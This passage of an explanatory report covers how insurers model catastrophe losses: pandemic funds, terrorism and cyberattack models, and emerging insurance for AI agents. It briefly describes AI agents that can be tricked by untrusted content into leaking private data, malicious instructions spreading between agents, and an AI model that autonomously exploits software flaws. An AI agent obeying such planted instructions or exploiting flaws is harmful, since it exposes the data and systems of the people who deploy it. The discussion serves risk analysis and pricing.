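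The largest change is a new World Bank fund that gives grants for preparedness measures such as laboratories and disease surveillance. The old facility could pay only countries that an outbreak had already reached. By early 2025 the new fund had raised $1.85 billion, according to Tacheva and colleagues, compared with an estimated annual shortfall of $10.5 billion in international aid.

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, set up a $500 million First Response Fund in June 2024. WHO assesses the outbreak and a Gavi committee decides whether to spend the money, which is close to the panel Zhu wanted. WHO declared mpox an international emergency on August 14, 2024, and by September 18 Gavi had agreed to buy 500,000 doses of vaccine with money from the fund. That was much faster than the bonds, but Madhav and colleagues warn that countries cannot easily predict what a committee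 will decide.

Insurance has continued on a smaller scale. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, has offered Senegal a policy that pays based on laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola and related diseases, or the number of districts with a meningitis epidemic. It is meant to pay at the start of an outbreak, when case counts are least reliable. Munich Re sells companies cover that can be triggered by government restrictions, which earlier models mostly left out. Customers must also prove their losses, which reduces basis risk but slows payment. PathogenRx, a similar product for businesses, had been on sale since 2018, so companies lacked pandemic cover in 2020 partly because few had bought it.

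Raising money quickly for outbreaks was still difficult in 2026. The High Level Independent Panel, a group of experts on pandemic financing, had proposed ways in 2025 to raise emergency funds within six to twelve months. In July 2026, as the Bundibugyo species of Ebola virus was spreading, the panel reported some progress in paying for research on vaccines and treatments but still called for faster funding in *HLIP Co-Chair Priorities for Urgent Action to Accelerate Financing for Ebola* (2026). Class B of the old bonds would have covered the virus, but only after it had killed at least 20 people in each of two countries.

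## Models of terrorism and cyberattack losses

Terrorists and hackers often consider how well potential targets are protected when choosing which to attack, whereas protecting a building does not change a hurricane's path. In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, Major (2002) identified human intelligence and intent as what sets terrorism apart from other catastrophes.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two thirds of it, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Commercial policies then generally did not exclude terrorism. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, note that nobody had modeled the concentration of insured value in Manhattan. The property damage and lost business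 income came to 21 times the cost of the next most expensive terrorist attack, an IRA bomb in London.

AIR had no terrorism model at first, so it ran attack scenarios over the list of insured property it used for natural disasters. Insurers used the results to set reserves, according to Claims Journal's *Industry Reports Progress on Terrorism Risk Modeling But Challenges Remain* (2007). In 2002 AIR, EQECAT and RMS each released a terrorism model.

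### Targets, weapons and blast damage

A terrorism model's event set pairs possible targets with weapons. For each plausible pairing, the model simulates the attack, calculates the insured loss, and assigns a yearly probability. Mitchell and Silke compared three models that insurers use.

| | RMS | Touchstone (formerly AIR) | Sunstone (Guy Carpenter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
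| Area with attack probabilities | Cities in seven countries | United States | Worldwide |
| Bomb size (kg of TNT) | 272–10,000 | 226–23,000 | Under 25 to 10,000 |
| Building type affects damage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main basis for frequency | Past attacks, difficulty of the attack, importance of the city | Expert panel and past attacks | Past attacks, adjusted by analysts |

Terrorism models calculate bomb damage much as hurricane models calculate wind damage, but they use distance from the explosion instead of wind speed. Engineers estimate the effects of pressure, fire and falling debris on the target and nearby buildings.

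To estimate frequency, AIR used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments separately and receive anonymous feedback on the others' answers. Its panel had a combined 100 years of counterterrorism experience, according to Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003). Sunstone instead weights past attacks by age. An attack has a weight of 0.65 for its first five years, 0.25 until it is ten years old, 0.08 until it is 25, and 0.02 after that. Analysts can then raise or lower the result by up to 20%. Under these weights, September 11 has counted for only 0.02 since its 25th anniversary in 2026, though nobody has shown that such an attack is now less likely.

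### How protecting one target endangers another

RMS based its first terrorism model on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people do. In Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002), the model's designer, Gordon Woo, compared al-Qaeda's activity to water following the path of least resistance.

Suppose an attacker can bomb one of two office towers and wants to do as much damage as possible. A successful attack would cause $1 billion in damage at tower A and $600 million at tower B, and either attack has a 50% chance of success. The expected damage is $500 million at A and $300 million at B, so the attacker chooses A.

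Tower A's owner then hires guards, who cut the chance of success there to 20%. B is now the better target, so the expected loss is $300 million, and all of it falls on B's insurer. A model that assumed the attacker would still choose A would put the expected loss at $200 million. Guards who cut the chance at A to 30% would have reduced the expected loss just as much. Any protection beyond that makes A safer but doesn't reduce the expected loss for the two towers combined.

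When one target is better protected, terrorists may attack another instead, so a terrorism modeler has to recalculate the probabilities for all the other targets. A hurricane modeler can credit each owner's precautions separately, because storm shutters on a house in Miami don't make a hurricane in Tampa more likely.

This calculation depends on knowing what attackers want, and a group that cares more about symbolism than damage might still choose A. It also doesn't predict the number of attacks. RMS's probabilities for individual targets are conditional on a successful attack, so the model needs a separate estimate of how often successful attacks occur.

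### Why insurers trusted the damage estimates more

Engineers can test how an explosion damages a wall, but not how often terrorists will attack. PropertyCasualty360's *Catastrophe Modeling Software Has Evolved In The Age Of Terrorism* (2002) reported that many experts considered predicting attacks pure guesswork, although others saw patterns in terrorist manuals and communications.

The record of past attacks is also misleading because it mostly leaves out the plots that police stopped. Police in one country might stop nine out of ten plots in a year, while another country might have a single plot that succeeds. Both would record one attack, but the first could suffer many more if its police became less effective. AIR's panel considered how often plots fail. Mitchell and Silke criticize Sunstone for not measuring this, and they criticize all three models for relying on judgment.

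Insurers could still use the models to find where they had too many policies. According to Business Insurance's *WTC attack drives efforts to quantify terrorism risks* (2006), nearly all insurers with substantial terrorism exposure were managing it with such models, even though the frequency of attacks remained unknown. Insurers commonly draw circles with a radius of 250 meters and add up everything they cover inside each one. This method is a more precise version of the old pin maps and doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is.

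The damage estimates have faults too. Sunstone treats a concrete tower the same as a wooden house at the same distance from an attack. RMS's search for concentrations uses circles that do not overlap, so two neighboring buildings can be counted in different totals. Mitchell and Silke proposed running all three models on the same list of properties, which would show how much these differences matter.

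### The federal backstop

After September 11, insurers and reinsurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. British insurers had faced a similar crisis in 1992, when major reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover after an IRA bomb in London, and the government agreed to pay most of the claims that premiums could not cover. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, partly because it feared that a lack of insurance would hold up construction and property sales.

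The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance, and in return the government shares large losses. It does so only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible.

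An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and a $500 million loss would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $300 million. That comes to $260 million, and the government would pay the other $240 million. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

The government does not need to know how often attacks occur, because it collects its money afterward. If the industry's total losses are below a set amount, $58.7 billion for 2026, the Treasury must use surcharges on commercial policies to recover 140% of what it paid. Insurers still have to price their own share of the losses. Excluding companies' in-house insurers, they earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, roughly the cost of the September 11 attacks. Because nobody knows how often attacks occur, nobody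 can tell whether those premiums were too high or too low.

### The Treasury's attack scenarios

The U.S. Treasury also asks insurers each year what a particular attack would cost them. Its *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes terrorists exploding a hijacked cargo jet over the data centers of Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers must assume that the blast destroys all property within 100 meters, half the value between 100 and 300 meters, and a quarter between 300 and 500 meters, and that fire causes additional losses. The previous year's scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey.

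| Insurers' estimates ($ billion) | Newark | Ashburn, property and workers | Ashburn, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | 1.5 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| Federal payment before surcharges | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The figures exclude small insurers and, like the Lloyd's scenarios, measure accumulation without giving a probability. Most of the Ashburn loss would come from businesses across the country that could not reach their data. The Treasury, like the PRA in 2022, let each insurer choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most, so the $12.9 billion probably overstates the cost of any single provider's failure.

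### Accumulation without a map

An insurer can limit its terrorism losses by capping how much it covers within 250 meters of a landmark, but a single cyberattack can hit companies as far apart as Ohio and Oregon if they depend on the same software. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) describes two main ways that a single cause can produce many claims. Malware can exploit a flaw in a widely used program and shut down many companies' own computers, or a cloud provider can fail and halt the operations of all the customers who rely on it. A cyber model therefore needs a list of the technology each company uses and a footprint for each event, meaning the share of companies it affects.

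The insured loss from a cyberattack depends on more than the number of organizations affected. In 2023 criminals used MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from about 2,620 organizations. Guy Carpenter gives a preliminary insured loss of $500 million, or about $190,000 per organization. An attack on the payment company Change Healthcare in 2024 affected about 63,000 organizations, with a preliminary insured loss of $50 million, or about $800 per organization.

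Hackers also change tactics in response to defenses. As companies got better at restoring their files, criminals relied less on locking files and more on threatening to publish stolen copies. By the third quarter of 2023, more than 90% of ransomware claims involved stolen data. Backups still reduce losses from business interruption, but they don't stop criminals from publishing stolen data, so a model fitted to older claims would overstate how much backups save.

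### Three vendors' estimates of the same market

Guy Carpenter ran three vendors' models on the same portfolio, which it built to represent the world's $16.6 billion cyber insurance market in 2024.

| Vendor | 1-in-50-year loss ($ billion) | 1-in-200-year loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| Guidewire Cyence | 9.3 | 24.1 |
| Moody's | 6.7 | 20.1 |

The highest estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss among the three models is 2.3 times the lowest, a much wider gap than among the four hurricane models for Texas. The frequency estimates differ even more. A $25 billion loss has a return period of about 50 years in CyberCube's model and more than 200 years in the other two.

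Guy Carpenter attributes the differences mostly to the vendors' footprints and partly to their event frequencies. Vendors rely heavily on expert judgment for both, because no cyber catastrophe has yet produced enough claims to calibrate a model. Their estimates are closer for data theft, which has many precedents, than for cloud failures. RMS (2019) had earlier taken part in what it called the first comparison of several cyber models' losses, which also found no consensus on extreme events.

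A year without a major cyber event gives modelers very little information about how often one occurs, though a product manager at Guidewire told Guy Carpenter that each such year "tells us something too." The chance of ten years without a $25 billion loss is 82% if the return period is 50 years and 95% if it is 200 years, so ten quiet years are only about 1.2 times as likely if the longer return period is correct.

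### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. Property Claim Services later put the insured loss at more than $3 billion, about 90% of it under property and other policies that did not mention cyberattacks. A model of cyber policies alone would have missed most of this loss, even if it had predicted the malware's spread perfectly.

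Estimates for a single victim could be just as far off. In October 2017 Property Claim Services estimated that insurers would pay the drug company Merck $275 million, but Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack, so Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, and the last insurers settled in 2024 on undisclosed terms.

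On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled more than 8 million Windows computers. CyberCube estimated within a week that cyber insurers would lose between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Guy Carpenter later wrote that losses had grown less than the market first expected, and counted the outage among mid-sized events with limited claims.

Companies restored 90% of the affected systems within 12 hours, and most cyber policies pay for lost income only after a waiting period of about that length. Suppose a company loses $10,000 an hour and its policy covers only the hours after the first 12. An 18-hour outage costs the insurer $60,000, and a 36-hour outage costs $240,000. Doubling the outage quadruples the claim, so a modest error in the modeled recovery time can cause a large error in the estimated loss. Guy Carpenter noted that vendors did not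 yet model such accidents adequately.

### War exclusions and cyber catastrophe bonds

Since March 31, 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The exclusion removes some of the largest losses from the insurer's exceedance curve, but only if the insurer can prove who was responsible. In its Ashburn scenario, the Treasury avoided a similar dispute over whether an exclusion applies by telling insurers to assume that exclusions for critical infrastructure would not.

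Insurers also sell some of their cyber risk to investors. In January 2023 Beazley arranged a $45 million cyber catastrophe bond that would pay if one attack on its customers produced more than $300 million of claims. By the end of that year, Beazley, AXIS, Swiss Re and Chubb had raised another $415 million through larger bonds. Hannover Re sold a small bond with a parametric trigger based on the length of a cloud outage.

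The $415 million is only about 1% to 2% of the three vendors' 1-in-200-year losses. Disagreement among the models also makes such bonds hard to price. If a bond started paying out when industry losses reached $25 billion, investors would have about a 2% chance each year of losing money under CyberCube's model and less than 0.5% under the others.

### AI agents and the market in 2026

Cyber insurance prices were in their fourth year of decline by May 2026, according to Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026). Insurers had prepared for growth that did not come, and they competed for the same customers. Ten companies provided about 87% of the reinsurance, so supply could fall sharply if one or two withdrew. Howden Re calculated that a cyber loss as large, relative to premiums, as the hurricane losses of 2005 or 2017 has a return period of only 10 to 18 years. That figure comes from a version of CyberCube's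 model, which gave the highest estimates of the three models Guy Carpenter compared.

Recent AI systems make past frequencies an even weaker guide. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. An AI agent with this ability could make attacks on many companies at once much cheaper. *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a Cyber Industry Steering Group paper by Moody's and three insurance firms, calls such attacks the "missing link" of cyber catastrophe models.

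When hackers' methods changed in the past, vendors revised the footprint and severity of their simulated events, and they can represent attacks by AI agents in the same way. Howden Re expects AI to speed up a trend toward more frequent losses and more lawsuits by third parties, which take longer to appear in insurers' results. But defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws first. If AI quadruples attempted attacks and better defenses stop half of those that would once have succeeded, successful attacks double. If the defenses stop nine in ten, successful attacks fall by 60%. Modelers cannot estimate the increase in attempts or the share stopped from claims that predate these systems. Trout and colleagues still list formal AI catastrophe scenarios among the things risk modelers need to develop.

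### What replaced the missing frequencies

For terrorism, insurers kept the parts of the catastrophe model that locate their policies and calculate blast damage. They have much less need for a reliable estimate of how often attacks will occur, because the federal program pays most of the loss above each insurer's deductible and recovers the money later. Congress has authorized the program until the end of 2027, though bills in both houses would extend it to 2034. Without the program, insurers would have to price the largest attacks themselves or exclude them where state law allows.

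Of the parts of a catastrophe model, the simulated events and the calculation of policy terms have carried over best to cyberattacks. Insurers know less about their cyber exposure than about the buildings they cover, because they often don't know which customers share a technology provider. They still use modeled frequencies, but they rely heavily on policy limits, waiting periods and war exclusions to contain the largest losses.

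Policy limits protect insurers less than they seem to, because one event can affect many policies. The Federal Insurance Office modeled the losses from a ransomware worm for 61 insurers that had collected $4.17 billion in premiums and promised up to $1.84 trillion of cover. The 1-in-1,000-year loss was $49.2 billion, less than 3% of the limits but almost 12 times the premiums.

The terrorism program would share such a loss only if the Treasury certified the attack as terrorism, which would exclude most attacks by criminals and all accidents. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research group, therefore wants Congress to create a separate reinsurance program for cyber losses. In its comments to the Treasury, FDD (2026) argued that private reinsurers cannot remove the limits on cyber insurance alone.

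## Attempts to model and insure AI losses

Businesses can buy insurance for losses that AI causes, but the largest policies on sale in 2026 pay at most $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in older policies that never mention AI. Because insurers have almost no past AI claims, researchers have tried to estimate losses from the logs of AI agents, tests of what AI can do, and hypothetical disasters.

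### Policies written for AI

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the market as of May 2026 and found these products, among others.

| Seller | Main losses covered | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | 2018 |
| AXA XL | Generative AI losses, as an addition to cyber insurance | October 2024 |
| Armilla | Errors by AI models and agents | April 2025 |
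| AIUC | Agents' false statements, data leaks and copyright infringement | July 2025 |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake | December 2025 |
| Testudo | AI liability of mid-sized companies | January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability of small businesses | March 2026 |

Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers the $50 million limit and ties its cover to an audit of the customer's AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a case for more AI insurance, and its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which has an interest in that case.

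Munich Re charges according to how much customers use the AI, and caps what it pays under each guarantee. For other policies, Trout and colleagues propose basing the price on how often a system fails in realistic tests and how heavily the customer uses it. The insurer would then adjust that price for the customer's industry and safeguards, and add a charge for failures that could affect many customers at once. Outsiders cannot tell whether current prices are high enough, because none of the sellers has published a claims history, and as of May 2026 Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years.

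### Exclusions and silent coverage

Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard AI exclusion to general liability policies, which cover a business for harm it does to others. ISO's forms (CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08) apply to generative AI, which ISO defines as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The definition includes both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that moves money, though the agent can do far more damage.

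The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in late 2025, filing an exclusion for any use of AI that would apply to policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia filed their own exclusions in 2025 and 2026. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers don't have to use an approved form, so the filings don't show how many policies now exclude AI.

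Insurers call cover for AI losses silent when a policy neither covers nor excludes AI by name. In 2024 criminals used a faked video of a chief financial officer to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Coalition's deepfake product would pay for the response to such a fraud, but the wording of the victim's crime policy determines whether an insurer owes the stolen money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. That would benefit customers, but insurers set the premiums for those policies without considering AI, a mistake they had also made with cyberattacks, as NotPetya showed.

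### A map of 55 threats

Leung and colleagues compared 55 ways that AI can cause a loss with a total of 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, the researchers classed 243 as covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded.

The count overstates how well AI is insured. The researchers classed a threat as covered if a company's marketing named it, whatever the contract said. They also applied ISO's exclusion to only three threats, although a court could read it much more broadly.

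Several products cover false statements by AI, copyright infringement, data leaks and model drift, in which a system gets worse as the world changes. Employees' use of unapproved AI tools falls mostly under silent coverage or exclusions. The researchers put three threats outside conventional insurance:

- **Unsafe design.** An agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out is easy to trick into leaking the data. Its owner should remove one of the three abilities before looking for insurance.
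- **Lies about AI.** Insurers have long refused to cover deliberate deception, and a company that exaggerates its use of AI is no exception.
- **Failure of a widely used model.** One fault could produce claims from thousands of companies. No product on the list covers the combined losses of many insurers.

A companion study compared the map with 3,054 AI incidents reported from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, since a model that slowly gets worse is less likely to make the news than a fraud.

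### Pricing an agent from its own actions

An insurer that knows only which AI model a customer uses cannot price the risk well, because the same model might summarize documents for one company and make payments for another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a price for each task from the agent's log, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

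Their program scores each action in the log on five features: how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The first feature multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. A fitted curve turns the combined score into a probability of loss, p. The expected claim is then:

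p × v × (1 − ρ) × (loss above the deductible, up to the limit)

Here v reflects how well the insurer can attribute the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share that the customer keeps. The premium is:

(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of outcomes

The θ term is a margin on the expected claim, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for the risk of a very bad outcome.

Suppose an AI agent is about to change a company's live database. In this invented example, the agent has a 5% chance of doing $200,000 of damage, and if it does, the insurer has an 80% chance of being able to trace the damage to it. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit, and the customer bears 10% of each claim. The loss above the deductible is $190,000, but the limit reduces the claim to $100,000, of which the insurer would pay $90,000. The chance of paying is 4% (80% of 5%), so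 the expected claim is $3,600.

The average claim in the worst 5% of outcomes is $72,000, because the insurer pays $90,000 in four fifths of them. With θ at 20% and λ at 0.3, the premium is $4,320 plus $21,600, or $25,920, about seven times the expected claim of $3,600. If a $500 human review would prevent half of the expected claim, saving $1,800, the program would require one before the agent acts.

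Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Charging every user of the same AI product one price gave an average error of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then left, and the price rose for those who remained.

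The $569 error is little evidence of how well the method would predict real claims. It mainly measures how closely the prices follow the researchers' own rules for calculating losses, whose dollar amounts they based on 31 public cases. A harder test used records of real coding agents. In pairs of one failed task and one successful task, the score ranked the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

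The results for reviews are more promising. On 1,000 real coding tasks, reviewing the 19% that the program picked out cut the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but stepped in on 51% of tasks. The researchers' rules also determined these dollar losses.

Accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. Raising λ to 1 increased the chance that premiums would cover all claims, from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The same change would raise the premium in the database example to $76,320. The method also works only for agents with a fixed job and fixed permissions, because an agent that can do anything has no comparable past tasks.

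### Estimating how much AI adds to cybercrime

Logs from a customer's own agents don't show what criminals will do with AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by governments. They calculated the expected yearly damage from each kind by multiplying four factors: the number of attacking groups, each group's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, then asked how AI would change them.

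For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they began with about 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with other gangs' software. They assumed that:

- 200 of the affiliates are skilled groups of about ten people;
- 40% of those groups, or 80, attack companies of the right size;
- 40% of the 80, or 32, both lock files and threaten to publish them;
- 29% of the 32, or about ten, break in through a software flaw.

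At 200 attempts per group, that comes to about 2,000 attacks a year. But the researchers thought there could be from one to 40 such groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts. That gives a range of 75 to 20,000 attacks a year, so the estimate was very uncertain even before accounting for AI.

To account for AI, the researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Of the 43 security experts they invited, nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how each factor would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task, then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took up to 50 estimates per expert for ransomware alone, so for the other eight attacks the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They then drew values at random from each expert's ranges to produce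 a distribution of total damage.

Small gains at each step of an attack can compound into a large gain overall. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 95%, the whole attack succeeds 60% of the time.

The best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models. Expected damage fell in the other two, which cover government spying and ransomware at large companies, but this may not be a real effect, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most damaging outcomes from the average. For the ransomware model that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

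Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, and the model is well suited to that. Its picture of current AI soon became outdated, because Claude Mythos Preview appeared four months later. The model estimates average yearly damage, but an insurer would also need to know how many customers one attack could hit.

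*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using benchmarks and simulated attacks in a similar way, but to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. The results would therefore guide developers and regulators rather than set premiums.

### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

Benchmarks measure only the dangers that someone has thought to test. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want to expand the list of disasters that people have imagined. They use the U.S. Treasury's terrorism scenario for 2024 as their template. In that scenario, a car bomb at a specific street corner spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

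The researchers want equally detailed scenarios for AI, but would ask underwriters for probabilities as well as losses. One team would write a scenario for a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and cost. The organizers would add the result to the estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the total, and commission another scenario.

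The main argument for this is mathematical. Suppose an imagined disaster has yearly frequency λ and average cost ξ, and an analyst who doesn't use scenarios would think of it anyway with probability π. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the premium formula.) On average, that analyst's estimate of yearly losses is wrong by:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

A disaster that has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion adds $100 million to expected annual losses. An analyst who has a 30% chance of thinking of it will underestimate those losses by an average of $70 million a year.

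This result assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they overestimate the probability by a factor of five, the scenario adds $500 million instead of $100 million, and the estimate is $400 million too high. That is a larger error than leaving the disaster out. Errors of that size are plausible, because insurers' estimates of the return period for a cloud outage varied widely in the PRA's 2022 test.

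The scenarios must also not overlap. If writers produce ten versions of one attack, and underwriters give each the probability of the whole class, the total will be ten times too high. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected risks, because an underwriter can question each step. But detail can also make a story more believable, so keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is a sensible but incomplete precaution.

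### Catastrophe scenarios for AI

Trout and colleagues want firms such as Verisk and Moody's, along with universities and regulators, to write AI scenarios that insurers could use to set capital and buy reinsurance. Each scenario would define the event, explain how losses spread from one company to the next, and estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss. A UK House of Commons committee has made a similar request.

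Several causes of widespread AI losses have been suggested as starting points for modeling. A cloud company could fail, or a court ruling could make AI developers liable for harms nobody had expected them to pay for. A malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent, or large numbers of agents could react to one another and set off something like a stock market crash. The most obvious danger is a fault in a popular model, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use.

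Modelers would need to know which companies depend on which AI model, but nobody systematically collects this information. Most developers of AI applications keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, which should limit the losses from an outage. A backup is much less useful if the first model keeps running but gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

Until modelers can estimate such losses, the report advises insurers to exclude failures of the underlying AI model. The insurer would then have to prove that the model, not the customer's setup, was at fault, which is often impossible without detailed logs. The exclusion would also leave customers uninsured against the event most likely to hurt many of them at once.

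### Why insurers fear correlated losses

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but that they cannot readily price a mistake by an AI provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies doesn't help. Suppose a shared failure occurs in a given year with probability q. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim per policy approaches:

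q(1 − q) × (average claim in a failure year − average claim in a normal year)²

If claims average $1,000 per policy in a normal year and $50,000 in a failure year, and the chance of a failure is 1% a year, the insurer must collect $1,490 per policy each year to break even in the long run, regardless of how many policies it sells. With 100,000 policies, it collects $149 million a year, but a failure costs it $5 billion. Doubling the number of policies doubles both figures.

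Kalinich is also listed as a contributor to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which holds that cover worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030, though contributors did not have to endorse all of it. The two positions are compatible if insurers exclude the shared failures or pass that risk on to someone with more capital.

### Mandatory cover and a government backstop

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds, and a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew and businesses stopped adopting AI. This is a worst case, and they give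 no probability for it.

Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. They also rate it the worst option for moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers would have to keep a substantial share of each loss to have a reason to demand precautions. For catastrophe bonds, nobody has found a trigger that would track insured losses. A bond that paid after a long outage would pay nothing if a model stayed online but gave harmful answers, much as the World Bank's bonds paid nothing for Ebola in Congo.

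Governments could also require AI developers to carry insurance, as American lawmakers required employers to do for workplace injuries in the early 1900s. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed. A similar rule for AI would ensure that accident victims had someone to collect from and would give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions.

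The rule would work only if developers could buy the cover. If a law required each developer to carry $10 billion of insurance, 200 times the largest limit on the market, developers would have to stop work unless the government provided most of the cover. Insurance could also make developers less careful unless premiums fell when they took precautions, and insurers do not yet have the claims data to tell which precautions work.

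Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, which some experts fear AI could cause. They suggest instead covering smaller disasters that could have the same causes, so that developers who neglected those dangers would pay more for insurance.

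## Which parts of a catastrophe model carry over to AI

The policy terms in a catastrophe model carry over to AI almost unchanged. Insurers could collect most of the exposure data, and researchers can measure some of the damage in tests. The event frequencies are the weakest part, because there is very little evidence about them.

### Listing the events

Clark's program could simulate any hurricane from a few features, such as central pressure and forward speed, but AI failures have no common set of features. Carpenter and colleagues point out that analysts can assign probabilities only to events they can describe and tell apart. In medicine, developing the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count drug injuries took more than a century.

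For failures that people have already thought of, modelers can draw on similar events. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) lists cloud outages, incidents at software suppliers and updates that made a model worse as the only substitutes for a loss history. These substitutes are imperfect because an AI failure can be harder to notice than a cloud outage. Trout and colleagues warn that a failing AI agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results.

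### 113 landfalls and no AI catastrophes

In 1986 hurricane insurers lacked useful claims data, but Clark had a record of 113 landfalls in 86 years, an average of 1.3 a year. If landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the count is its square root, about 10.6, so the average has a standard error of about 9%.

An AI catastrophe here means one failure that causes large losses at many companies. Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that neither flaws shared by many AI systems nor failures among interacting agents had yet produced a major loss. If the true rate of catastrophes is r a year, the chance of having none in three years is e^(−3r), which falls to 5% when r is about 1. A three-year record with no catastrophe would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. It would be consistent with one catastrophe every ten years or one every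 thousand years.

The estimate then depends on what the modeler believed beforehand. Suppose three modelers start with average guesses of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 catastrophes a year, and each is very unsure (each holds an exponential distribution with that mean). After n events in T years, Bayes' rule turns a guess of m into:

(1 + n) / (1/m + T)

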